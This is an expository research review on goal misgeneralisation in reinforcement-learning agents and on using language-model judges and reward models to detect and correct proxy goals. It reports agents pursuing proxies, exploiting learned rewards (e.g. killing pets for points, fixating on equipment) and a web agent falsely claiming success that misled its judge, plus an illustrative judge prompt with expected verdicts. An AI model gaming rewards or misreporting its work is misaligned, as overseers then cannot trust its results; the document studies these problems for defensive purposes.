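Before choosing a remedy for a particular proxy, a designer needs to know what the agent might be pursuing instead of the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trace the problem to features that predict the reward only in training, so the designer can look for these features without a language model. The designer lists everything that tends to be present when the agent earns its reward (a place, a colour, a nearby object, a time in the episode), changes one of these at a time, and watches how the trained agent behaves.

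Abdel Sadek and colleagues did something like this by varying the position of the cheese. They built 122 mazes with the same walls and starting square but the cheese in a different place in each, then coloured each cheese position on a map by the agent's average return. The maps revealed blind spots where particular agents failed to collect the cheese. At 512 steps per maze, the test took about 62,000 steps for each agent, compared with 200 million to train it.

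Such a search covers only the features the designer thinks of. A language model can suggest others, as GPT-4 did when it listed eight possible problems, including the position of the cheese. The other seven were false leads, but checking them takes little work where levels are easy to generate, because running a trained agent takes little compute. It would take far more work if each check meant rearranging a warehouse for a robot.

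Another approach is to derive logical rules from examples of the agent's behaviour, which is called rule induction. *Detecting and Mitigating Goal Misgeneralisation with Logical Interpretability Tools*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, applies this to agents in a set of toy environments and produces several different explanations for the same agent's behaviour. If two of these explanations fit everything the agent did in training but predict different moves in a new level, that level is a good place to test the agent.

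A handful of test levels is not enough to settle the suspicion, whatever its source. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often with no explainable reason for choosing one over another. They suspect that subtle features of the environment influence the choice, so a mouse that finds the cheese in five new mazes may still go to the corner in the sixth.

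The test levels must also be solvable. If walls block every route to the cheese, a cheese-seeking mouse will fail just as a corner-seeking mouse does, and a judge comparing their paths may reward an irrelevant difference.

### Training on the separating levels

The simplest way to use these levels is to add them to the training set. Nait El Barj and Sautory set this solution aside because of two obstacles, a missing reward function and a fixed training environment, which need different responses.

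A designer who can compute the true reward in the new levels and train on them has little reason to use a judge. In the illustration above, tripling the share of separating levels has the same effect as tripling the penalty, and it introduces no labelling errors. The share needed varies by task. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, described below, ordinary training needed about 10% in two games and 1% in a third.

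If the reward is missing but training on the new levels is possible, a judge could supply the reward in those levels. Even a poor judge might then be good enough, because where the designer applies the reward can matter much more than how accurate the judge is. Suppose half of the training levels separate the goals, and in those levels pursuing the proxy earns 0.54 less under the judge's reward, as in the example of the 77% accurate judge. Averaged over all the training levels, the proxy then earns 0.27 less, which is more than five times the tolerance of 0.05. If the designer instead applies the same reward in the original training set, and only 2% of its levels separate the goals, the average difference is about 0.011, well below the tolerance.

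Nait El Barj and Sautory didn't try this version. Whittingham's robot experiment comes closest, but it corrected an incomplete reward rather than a proxy goal.

The scheme from the maze experiment makes most sense if the designer can't change the training environment. But the judge needs trajectories to compare, so the agent must still be run in situations that separate the proxy goal from the intended one. The scheme therefore suits a designer who can collect a few hundred episodes in those situations, but not the millions that reinforcement learning usually takes. One example is a robot trained in a simulator that can't reproduce some feature of the building where the robot will work. Such cases surely exist, but they are a narrower class than cases where the reward is hard to specify. Even then, the simulator must separate the two goals to some extent, or there will be no difference in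 behaviour for the new reward to reinforce.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

A designer who can compute the reward everywhere but has no idea what the proxy might be can automate the search. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose doing this with *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent actually gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

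In regret-based environment design, a second program, called the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. The aim is to minimise the highest expected regret that any mixture of levels can produce. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary will select those mazes even if they were rare to begin with. This works without anyone specifying the proxy.

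Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment, however rare the separating levels were in training. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal in every level and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of zero then has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every mixture of levels, including the deployment distribution. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it weakens when the agent sees just part of its environment.

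To see how close current methods come to this ideal, they ran experiments in three small maze games:

- Cheese in the Corner is a simplified version of the original maze game.
- Cheese on a Dish tempts the mouse with a dish that usually holds the cheese.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it pays to collect every key. The separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time on them.

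The researchers varied the share of separating levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents only on separating levels. Ordinary training on a fixed distribution, known as domain randomisation, failed in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until the share reached about 10%, but succeeded in Cheese on a Dish from about 1%. Longer training was a poor substitute for more separating levels. In Cheese on a Dish, when fewer than one level in a thousand was separating, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

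The researchers tried two kinds of adversary. PLR (prioritised level replay) samples levels from the training distribution and keeps those with the highest estimated regret in a store of 4,096. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it has trained on, such as moving a wall, so one useful level can produce many similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, all versions of both methods generalised correctly when 1% of levels separated the goals, and some did so at lower shares. In all three games, ACCEL was robust at every share above zero when it was given the exact best return for each level.

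In most real tasks nobody knows the best possible return, so the adversary has to estimate it. These experiments used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level as the estimate. This worked much less well in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely opens all three by luck, so the estimate was too low and the adversary undervalued the levels that mattered most.

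Replacing the true reward with a judge's score would create a similar risk, because an adversary searching for high regret would tend to find levels where the judge is wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the separating levels, and acknowledge that real reward functions may be misspecified in such unusual cases.

The adversary also needs a way to reach separating levels. PLR cannot select them if the training distribution contains none. ACCEL succeeded even at $\alpha = 0$ when its edits could move the cheese to any square, but in that case the designer had already built the crucial variation into the editor.

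It also matters that the adversary selects levels for high regret, not simply for low scores. When the researchers made it choose the levels with the lowest returns, it filled most of its store with mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, such mazes made up about 80% of the store for most training distributions, whereas they made up about 18% of ordinary non-separating levels. The agents never learned to perform well in any kind of level, probably because they rarely received a reward.

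Training with an adversary took about 80 minutes per run in the two cheese games, compared with 40 minutes for ordinary training. The extra time is modest for a task with a good simulator and a reward that can be computed in every level, and for such tasks adversarial training has much stronger support than a language model judge. A judge is worth considering when the true reward is unavailable in the levels that the adversary would need.

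### Asking an expert during deployment

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the problem may call for different assumptions if a designer has no separating situations to train on before deployment, and they cite work in which the agent asks for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in CoinRun. After the usual training, the agent played 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. When it was unsure, it could hand over that step to an expert, a second agent that had been trained with randomly placed coins and stood in for a human supervisor.

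The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty based on the probabilities the agent gave to its possible actions. All five improved its performance, even when it rarely asked for help, and none was clearly better than the rest. But the agent mostly asked for help at the wall on the far right, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when the coin first appeared in an unusual place.

Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector on what the agent observes. This worked better than the action-based measures, particularly when the detector used the agent's internal representation rather than the raw image. But asking for help at random moments did about as well as the best anomaly detector and significantly better than all five measures of uncertainty. Random requests probably helped because they came throughout the level, so the expert could steer the agent before it ran past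 the coin.

To find out how much better an agent could do, they trained two controllers on the *test* levels to decide when the expert should take over. Both far outperformed the other methods. The controller given the game image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given only the agent's internal representation called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether to jump.

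Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation may not contain the coin. The evidence is indirect. Many coins lay on ledges, so asking near ledges was a good strategy even without seeing the coin. Still, the controller with access to the image used the coin, though it could have used the same strategy.

If they are right, a judge's reward for going to the coin can't simply redirect an agent that no longer detects coins, because the agent must first learn to detect them again. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues examined did track the cheese's position, so the maze may have been a relatively easy case to repair.

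Asking for help has an advantage over a judge when nobody can build the separating situation in advance, or even foresee it. But the supervisor must be available, and the agent must ask before it makes a serious mistake, a timing problem that the uncertainty measures handled badly. Trinh and colleagues did not penalize the agent for using the supervisor's time, and instead compared methods at equal rates of asking. Help does not by itself correct the agent's goal, so the agent continues to need it.

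### Describing the goal to the agent

The result for $\alpha = 0$ limits only what a *reward* can achieve on confounded levels. Supervised learning has the same difficulty, for example when a bird classifier relies on the background of the photograph. *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language* argues that preventing this requires information beyond the labelled data. An agent might get this extra information from something other than reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) claim in *CoinRun* that an agent using their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation solves the CoinRun problem with no new reward information from the new environment.

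A more familiar way to add information is to describe the task to the agent in words, so that the policy chooses actions based on the state and an instruction such as "go to the cheese". This instruction identifies the cheese as the goal, while a reward of 10 is equally consistent with the goal being the cheese or the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this as a way to influence the agent's inductive bias towards the intended goal.

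An instruction can work only if the agent has learned what the words refer to. If every training maze comes with the same instruction and the cheese is always in the corner, the mouse can ignore the instruction or treat "cheese" as a name for the corner. It would need other tasks that separate the two, such as being told to go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, or a language model already trained on enough text and images to recognise cheese. In the environment studied by Dorn et al., the designers could specify some goals explicitly and the agents still tended to pursue a mixture of goals, which is a reason for caution.

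If an agent already follows many different instructions reliably, a clear description takes less work than a judge, because nobody has to collect and label trajectories. It also avoids giving the agent a reward model to exploit. A description offers little for an agent like the mouse, which has only had one task, unless the designer is prepared to train the agent on others.

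## Getting reliable judgements of trajectories

Once a designer has trajectories from separating situations, they have to choose how to present them to the judge and what to ask. Most evidence on these choices comes from judges of agents that operate web browsers, phones and desktop computers. It applies only indirectly to proxy goals, because these judges usually decide whether a run completed its task and seldom which goal the agent was pursuing.

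### What the judge sees

A text grid like the one GPT-4 received contains everything about a maze, but the judge has to trace the path through the coordinates. Captions such as "turned left at the fork, stopped in the corner" are easier to read, but whoever writes the captioning code decides which events to mention. If the captions leave out the cheese, the judge can't detect that the mouse ignored it. A picture of the final state doesn't show the route, so a mouse that came across the cheese on its way to the corner looks like one that was searching for it.

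Even a full set of screenshots may not show the result of a software task. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists files, databases and application memory among what may not appear on the screen. For example, an agent can type the right text into a document without saving it.

Agents built on language models also write out their reasoning, and judges rely on this text. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges of computer-using agents. Each judge normally saw the last five screenshots and the agent's written thoughts and actions at every step. Removing the thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and reversed 22.7% of the verdicts. Removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, and changing the selection of screenshots lowered it by less than half a point.

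A mistaken agent can mislead a judge that reads its commentary. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one in the first row and wrote that this was the right product, and the judge believed it. Showing the judge only the actions would remove such claims but make its judgements slightly less accurate.

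Giving a judge more evidence can make its judgements worse. When Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a screenshot of the final page, 64.5% of the runs it approved were real successes. The figure fell to 62.1% when they added the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its elements. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, always included the decisive screenshot and found that adding others from the same run still lowered the judge's performance. Adding noise images of the same length did not lower it, so the drop seems to come from similar-looking evidence and not from length alone. Their judge reads a short text summary of every step and looks up individual screenshots as needed.

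Logs can also be incomplete. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta et al., 2026) describes a log format that omits the options an agent considered and rejected, and records a person's correction as an ordinary observation. A judge reading such a log could not tell whether the agent changed course by itself or because a person corrected it.

### What to ask

The designer wants to know whether the agent will pursue the intended goal in new situations, but a single trajectory cannot show this. Let $P(E \mid g)$ be the probability of some evidence $E$ if the mouse wants the cheese, and $P(E \mid \tilde g)$ its probability if the mouse wants the corner. The evidence multiplies the odds of cheese-seeking against corner-seeking by

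$$\frac{P(E \mid g)}{P(E \mid \tilde g)}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the cheese is in the corner, because both mice then take the same path. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere, and a cheese-seeking mouse reaches it in 95% of mazes while a corner-seeking mouse comes across it in 20%. One success then multiplies the odds by 4.75, three successes in independently generated mazes multiply them by about 107, and one failure divides them by 16.

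A judge that sees only one path and has to predict how the mouse will generalise must rely on general assumptions about mice and mazes. It is better to ask the judge what the mouse did in each of many separating mazes, and then infer from all the answers how the mouse generalises.

The language model can judge whether the mouse succeeded in each maze or whether it pursued the intended goal. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a judge for web agents, the Universal Verifier, that makes a similar distinction. It gives one score for the outcome and another for the process, which is how well the agent acted given what the environment allowed. An agent that finds the right product but then meets a login wall can get full marks for process although it failed. Likewise, a mouse that heads straight for the cheese but runs out of time before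 reaching it has pursued the intended goal.

Process is harder to judge than outcome, even for people. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement between human annotators with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.53 to 0.57 on outcomes but only 0.36 to 0.45 on process. Language models also struggle to judge process. Sun, Cheng and colleagues had them rate how well the actions in 440 successful runs matched the intent of the task. The score weights the two levels of human rating equally, so a judge that always chose the higher level would score 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 58.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52.9%.

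This favours asking a simple question about a situation chosen to distinguish the two goals. For example, if the cheese is far from the corner, the answer to "Did the mouse reach the cheese?" separates them fairly well. Asking about fidelity adds noise but is worthwhile when many runs fail for unrelated reasons, such as a short time limit.

### How the judge answers

Pairwise preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula directly, and the judge doesn't have to score trajectories on a consistent scale. Their main weakness is sensitivity to order. Suppose the judge prefers trajectory A to trajectory B with strength $d$ and has a bias $b$ towards whichever comes first. It chooses A with probability $\sigma(d+b)$ when A comes first and $\sigma(d-b)$ when B does, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. For $d = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, these probabilities are 82% and 62%. Their average is 72%, close to the 73%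 for an unbiased judge.

If the judge is deterministic and always follows the sign of the total, it gives opposite answers in the two orders for any pair with $|d| < |b|$, and the pair counts as a tie, as in the maze experiment. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. It also doesn't correct a preference for long paths or confident commentary, because those features stay with the trajectory when the order changes.

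Absolute scores need only one call per trajectory, but the judge has to apply the same scale every time. The judges in *OSReward* were better at ranking trajectories by quality than at scoring them, which suggests that they detected differences their scores did not reflect.

A rubric breaks the question into separate criteria. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their improvement in agreement with people to better rubrics, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Their early rubrics contained requirements that the user had never stated, and some penalized one mistake several times because later criteria depended on earlier ones. They also found that a model that writes and applies the rubric in a single call tailors the criteria to what the agent did. This would be a serious fault with a proxy goal, because a rubric written after the mouse has run to the corner might reward an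 efficient route there. To avoid this, they write the rubric from the task alone. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-using agents, also runs the judge separately for each criterion, which takes 6.5 calls per run on average.

Ranking a batch is efficient when trajectories are short. One ranking of six paths through the same maze gives 15 pairwise preferences, though a single misreading can make several of them wrong. Batch ranking is less suitable for long trajectories, because judges have a lot of trouble with even two at a time.

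In any of these formats, the judge should give its reasons before its verdict, the reverse of the order the maze experiment required. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) tested the order with a judge that scored the quality of 54 directories of source code from 1 to 5. The judge matched the reference score for 42.6% of directories when it gave the score first, and for 51.9% when it gave its reasons first under the same scoring rules. Four earlier rounds of rewriting the instructions had brought no improvement. The difference is five directories, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the change is easy to make.

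### A prompt for a small maze

The following prompt applies these points to a mouse that always found the cheese in the top right corner during training. It is an illustration, not a prompt from a published experiment.

A mouse moves through a maze one square at a time. Its task is to reach the cheese, wherever it is. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner, so the mouse may have learned to go to that corner instead.

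Squares are written (row, column). Row 1 is at the top.
S = start, C = cheese, # = wall, . = open

1 2 3 4 5
 1   . . . . .
 2   . # # # #
 3   . # # # #
 4   . # # # #
 5   S . . C .

Path A: (5,1) (4,1) (3,1) (2,1) (1,1) (1,2) (1,3) (1,4) (1,5)
Path B: (5,1) (5,2) (5,3) (5,4)

The notes on each path should include the square where it ends and whether the cheese is there. They should also include the first square where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner separate, and which route the mouse took.

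Then give each path one verdict:
FAITHFUL    fits a mouse seeking the cheese better than one seeking
            the corner
UNFAITHFUL  fits a mouse seeking the corner better
UNCLEAR     fits both about equally well

End with one line: PREFER A, PREFER B or TIE.
```

On path A, the proxy-seeking path, the mouse turns away from the cheese on its first move and ends in the corner, so the verdict should be UNFAITHFUL. Path B ends at the cheese, so its verdict should be FAITHFUL. The last line should read PREFER B, or PREFER A if we swap the two paths.

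The prompt names the suspected proxy because the question is otherwise too open. For example, Path B also fits a mouse that is trying to reach square (5,4), and no judge could rule that out from one maze. But naming one proxy may lead the judge to overlook others that the designer hasn't thought of.

We can check the judge by moving the cheese to (1,5). Path A then ends at the cheese, but the correct verdict is UNCLEAR, because both kinds of mouse would take that path. A judge that answers FAITHFUL is only reporting that the mouse reached the cheese.

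Even when a program can't fully judge a task, it can often determine some of the relevant facts, such as where the agent ended up. The designer should put those facts in the prompt and ask the language model to judge only what the program can't determine.

### How accurate judges are now

*Precision* and *recall* measure how accurately a judge identifies successful runs. Precision is the share of approved runs that succeeded. When it is low, many rewards go to failed runs, which in a separating situation include runs that pursue the proxy. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge approves. When it is low, the agent often gets no reward for doing what the designer wants, which slows learning.

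Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents and compared 12 judges with the labels. None of the judges reached 70% precision. Hand-written rules were more precise but missed many successes. For example, one rule accepted only a name, so it rejected a correct answer written as a full sentence.

Later judges have higher precision, but some have much lower recall. On 292 of these runs, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports 77–89% precision for generative judges, which write out their answers, but only 35–65% recall. Part of the difference between judges comes from how readily they approve a run. Among models that output a probability of success and approve a run at 0.5 or above, Kev-4B had 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall, while Jev 1.14 had 87.5% and 53.3%. A designer with some labelled runs can adjust that threshold.

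| Runs | Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRewardBench* | Hand-written rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| *AgentRewardBench* | GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| *AgentRewardBench* | SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 79.2% |
| CUAStepBench, chosen to be hard | GPT-5.5 using the Codex tool | 87.2% | 70.3% |
| CUAStepBench, chosen to be hard | Human expert | 80.3% | 84.1% |
| *OSReward*, all runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 86% | 91.1% |
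| *OSReward*, hard runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 50% | 69.8% |

Wan and colleagues made the comparisons involving SeekJudge-9B and CUAStepBench, both of which they built. The two precision figures for Claude Opus 4.8 are calculated from the share of successes it accepted and the share of failures it rejected.

The hard runs in *OSReward* are mostly ones on which human annotators disagreed, and they include many failures that look like completed tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on them with 69.7% accuracy, about what a judge would get by rejecting every run. One small open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, approved 98.5% of the hard failures. Across all runs and judges, wrongly approved failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one.

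If an agent receives a reward of 1 for each approval, succeeding instead of failing raises its average reward by the judge's recall minus the judge's false approval rate. For Claude Opus 4.8, this difference is 0.80 on the full set and 0.39 on the hard runs. The figure for the hard runs is below the 0.54 calculated earlier for a judge with 77% accuracy. It may be the more relevant figure for some proxy goals, because an agent that pursues a proxy competently can look purposeful and successful. A mouse sitting in a corner while the cheese is in plain view elsewhere should be much easier to judge.

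Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. A judge that approves 90% of successes and 10% of failures has 90% precision if half the runs succeed. Its precision falls to 50% if only one run in ten succeeds, which may happen when an agent with a strong proxy goal enters separating situations.

The human labels in these benchmarks are uncertain too. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that *AgentRewardBench* counts as successes and judged 8 to be failures under their own guidelines. None of these benchmarks covers robots or agents in mazes, so their figures can give only a rough idea of how reliable judgements would be there.

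### Letting the judge look for evidence

Better evidence can greatly reduce false approvals. The Universal Verifier matches screenshots to each criterion in its rubric and examines the most relevant screenshots. On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, it wrongly approved 8% of failures, compared with 40% for WebJudge, an earlier judge. It still wrongly rejected 31% of successes. Giving WebJudge the newer model used by the Universal Verifier lowered its false approval rate only to 26%, so much of the gain came from how the verifier handles evidence.

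Other judges use evidence from outside the recorded run. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge inspect the computer after the agent has finished. The judge looks at the available applications and files, turns the instruction into a list of requirements, and checks each one by reading files, querying databases or examining the screen. It can use the agent's claim to have finished to guide the search, but not as proof. It can confirm a requirement from one reading of saved data, but needs two separate checks to reject one. It abstains if the evidence is inconclusive.

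| Environment | Judge | Precision | Recall | Failures approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | Sees screenshots only | 79.3% | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 90.6% | 87.9% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | Sees screenshots only | 68.2% | 75.0% | 27.9% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 80.3% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | Sees screenshots only | 42.9% | 60.0% | 24.8% |
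| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 77.4% | 60.0% | 5.4% |

These are again the makers' own figures, and they count abstentions as rejections. VeriCUA abstained on 18% to 30% of runs, depending on the environment. The conditions were favourable. On AndroidWorld, for example, VeriCUA could read every data store used by the benchmark's official checker, whose verdicts were treated as the correct answers. In a simulator, the equivalent is to let the judge query the simulator's state. A designer can also leave runs on which the judge abstains out of training, which is safer than training on a guess.

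### Checking the judge before training

The designer should check the judge on runs that weren't used to write or adjust the prompt, holding out whole levels or tasks so that the same trajectory doesn't appear on both sides of the split. People should label these runs before they see the judge's answers. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some had probably missed a real mistake, and others may have deferred to the verifier. If people's first verdicts are recorded, the designer can investigate any that change.

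The sample needs enough runs of each kind, because a judge can score well overall while approving most proxy-seeking runs. If the judge catches 45 of 50 such runs, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Labelling a mouse's path takes seconds, but labelling the 1,019 runs of long computer tasks in *OSReward* took about 800 hours of human work, including repeated reviews.

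Swapping the order of each pair helps show how often the verdict depends on position, but some verdicts would change even if the order stayed the same. Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that repeating the same question with some randomness in the model's output reversed 6–9% of verdicts. The designer should therefore also repeat a few pairs in the same order and compare how often the verdict changes with and without the swap.

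Adding more judges helps only a little. In *OSReward*, a majority vote among the three best judges gained about one point over the best single judge, because the judges tended to fail on the same runs. Keeping only the runs on which strong judges agree is more useful for collecting training data, and *OSReward* retained about 85% of its judged runs this way. However, the discarded runs may be the ones where the proxy is hardest to tell from the intended goal.

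The software around the judge needs checking as well. In one failure Wahi describes, an automatic optimiser replaced a judge's scoring rules with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing readable scores, and the software silently recorded a 3 each time. The average error improved from 0.96 to 0.92 because most human scores were near the middle. With pairwise preferences, recording unreadable answers as ties could hide a similar breakdown.

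Agreement on a small tuning set can also overstate how well a judge matches human scores. Wahi's code-quality judge exactly matched the human scores on 80% of the 15 directories used to tune its prompt, but on only 51.9% of all 54. If the 54 include those 15, and the judge gave them the same scores both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Overfitting may not explain all of this fall. Agreement on 12 of 15 directories is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%. The reference scores for the other 39 came from a second model adjusted to human scores, so the later figure partly measures agreement between two models. The designer would still have been wrong to trust the 80% figure, and a trajectory judge tuned on a handful of mazes carries the same risk.

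### Whether judging is easier than doing

The maze experiment seemed to support the claim that judging a task is easier than doing it, since GPT-4 classified 77% of paths correctly but solved only 10% of mazes. The VeriCUA tests allow a fairer comparison because the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, both carried out the tasks and judged them. Based on the published error rates, it completed about 46% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, 44% in OSWorld and 24% in ScienceBoard. When it judged runs from screenshots alone, it was correct on 78%, 73% and 72% of them, respectively.

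These percentages exaggerate the advantage, since a yes-or-no verdict is often right by chance. Rejecting every run would have been correct 54%, 56% and 76% of the time. On ScienceBoard the judge therefore did worse than if it had rejected every run, although it could tell successes from failures to some extent, approving 60% of successes and 25% of failures. With VeriCUA's access to files and program state, the same model was right 86% of the time. Much of the advantage of judging thus depends on whether success leaves evidence that the judge can inspect.

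A more capable model isn't always a better judge. When Sun, Yu and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hard runs from *OSReward*, VeriCUA's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.1%, but a simpler checklist judge's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.7%.

Some defects take nearly as much skill to recognise as to avoid. Wahi's judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The program kept reserving memory without releasing it and would eventually crash under sustained load. The code looked tidy, and finding the fault required predicting what would happen when it ran. Judging an agent's goal can require the same kind of prediction.

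## Turning judgements into a reward the agent can learn from

A judge gives verdicts on the trajectories it sees, but reinforcement learning needs a number for everything the agent does. A designer can supply these numbers by calling the judge on every episode, training a reward model once on stored verdicts, or updating the reward model as the agent learns. Researchers tried all three between 2023 and 2024, on tasks with no known proxy goal and with language models that are now several generations old. The success rates are mostly of historical interest, but the resources each method required and the ways the rewards went wrong still matter to designers.

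### Calling the judge on every episode

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 as the reward function itself. They gave it a prompt containing a description of the task, the user's objective as a phrase or a few examples, an account of the episode in words, and a question about whether the outcome met the objective. A short program turned the answer into a reward of 0 or 1 for the agent.

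One of their tests was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The agent had to learn to reject the offers its user would reject, such as those below 30% of the total. GPT-3 labelled offers accurately when given ten examples, or a single example with a short explanation. When it was given a single example without the explanation, its labelling accuracy was about 32% lower on average, and the trained agents were about 29% less accurate. The agents were generally about as accurate as the labels they learned from, which is unsurprising in a game that lasts one step.

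The main difficulty with direct judging is the number of calls to the language model. Kwon and colleagues avoided it in this game, and in their similarly short matrix games, by having GPT-3 label the possible outcomes in batches and saving the answers. In a longer task almost every episode is new, so saved answers would rarely apply. As a rough guide to the time needed, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, labelled about 810,000 one-line game messages in 20 hours with a small language model on one graphics card. Their agents took two billion steps, so labelling every step at that rate would have taken more than five years.

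Direct judging takes much less computing time in a maze. If episodes last 50 steps, the mouse's final 25 million steps contain 500,000 episodes. The same server could label these in about 12 hours if each took no longer than a game message, or in about five days if whole paths took ten times as long. Computing time is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid direct judging in a small environment.

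Direct judging also means the judge sees what the agent is doing now, so the agent can't drift into behaviour that no judge has assessed. But one score per episode doesn't show which moves earned it, and every mistake by the judge goes straight into the agent's reward. A reward model can average out some of those mistakes and reward individual moves.

### Training a reward model once

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on a language model's preferences and used it in NetHack, a game where the player explores a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters and objects. NetHack is hard for reinforcement learning because episodes are long and many of its tasks give no reward until the agent has done many things correctly.

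NetHack displays a short text message on 10–20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues used these messages as captions for the screens. They collected screens from agents at many stages of training, to cover both clumsy and skilful play, and drew 500,000 pairs from them. Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, then compared the two messages in each pair. The researchers prompted it to prefer agents that maximise the game score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. They also had it summarise what it knew of NetHack and analyse both messages before it chose one or declined to choose.

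A small network learned to predict these preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. Because each comparison involved single screens and not whole trajectories, the network gave a reward $r_\phi(m)$ directly to each message $m$. The researchers rescaled these rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then changed them in two ways:

$$R_J(m) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(m)\,/\,N(m)^3 & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \geq \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

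The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median reward, so the less preferred half of the distribution gets no reward. This removes some of the noise from Llama's less reliable preferences. $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. A message earns its full reward the first time, an eighth of it the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time. Its total reward over the episode never exceeds about 1.2 times the first reward, so the agent gains little by repeatedly opening and closing the same door.

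Dividing by the counts was essential, because a judge that knows the game well may still not know what the agent can do. Llama favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful to a human player, but the agent in the score task had no action for using them. Without the counts, the agent got stuck endlessly trying to use this equipment.

With this reward alone, agents achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score, and combining the two raised the score further. On tasks that give a reward only when the agent reaches the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the environment reward alone never succeeded, while agents trained with Motif made substantial progress. Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of this to anticipation. Llama preferred messages about opening doors and finding hidden passages, so the agent received a reward for these steps well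 before they led to further progress.

The prompt also changed what the agents did. They killed 150% more monsters with a prompt favouring combat than with one that included no preferences, and collected 106% more gold with a prompt favouring gold. Agents trained on the game score killed their own pet in 99.4% of episodes, because doing so earns points. Agents trained with Motif's reward killed it in 33.4% of episodes, though the rate varied widely between runs.

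The threshold may be a mistake when the aim is to correct a proxy goal. Nait El Barj and Sautory thought that their method worked by penalising a mouse that went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. A threshold at the median would turn that penalty into a zero, the same reward as for an uneventful move. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Their least preferred messages included ones about kicking a kitten, and the threshold treated these the same as any other message in the lower half.

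Anticipation also has a risk, because a reward for opening doors can teach an agent to value doors for their own sake, much as Shah and colleagues' agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. The counts limit this within an episode, but they don't prevent the agent from seeking new doors when it should be doing something else.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

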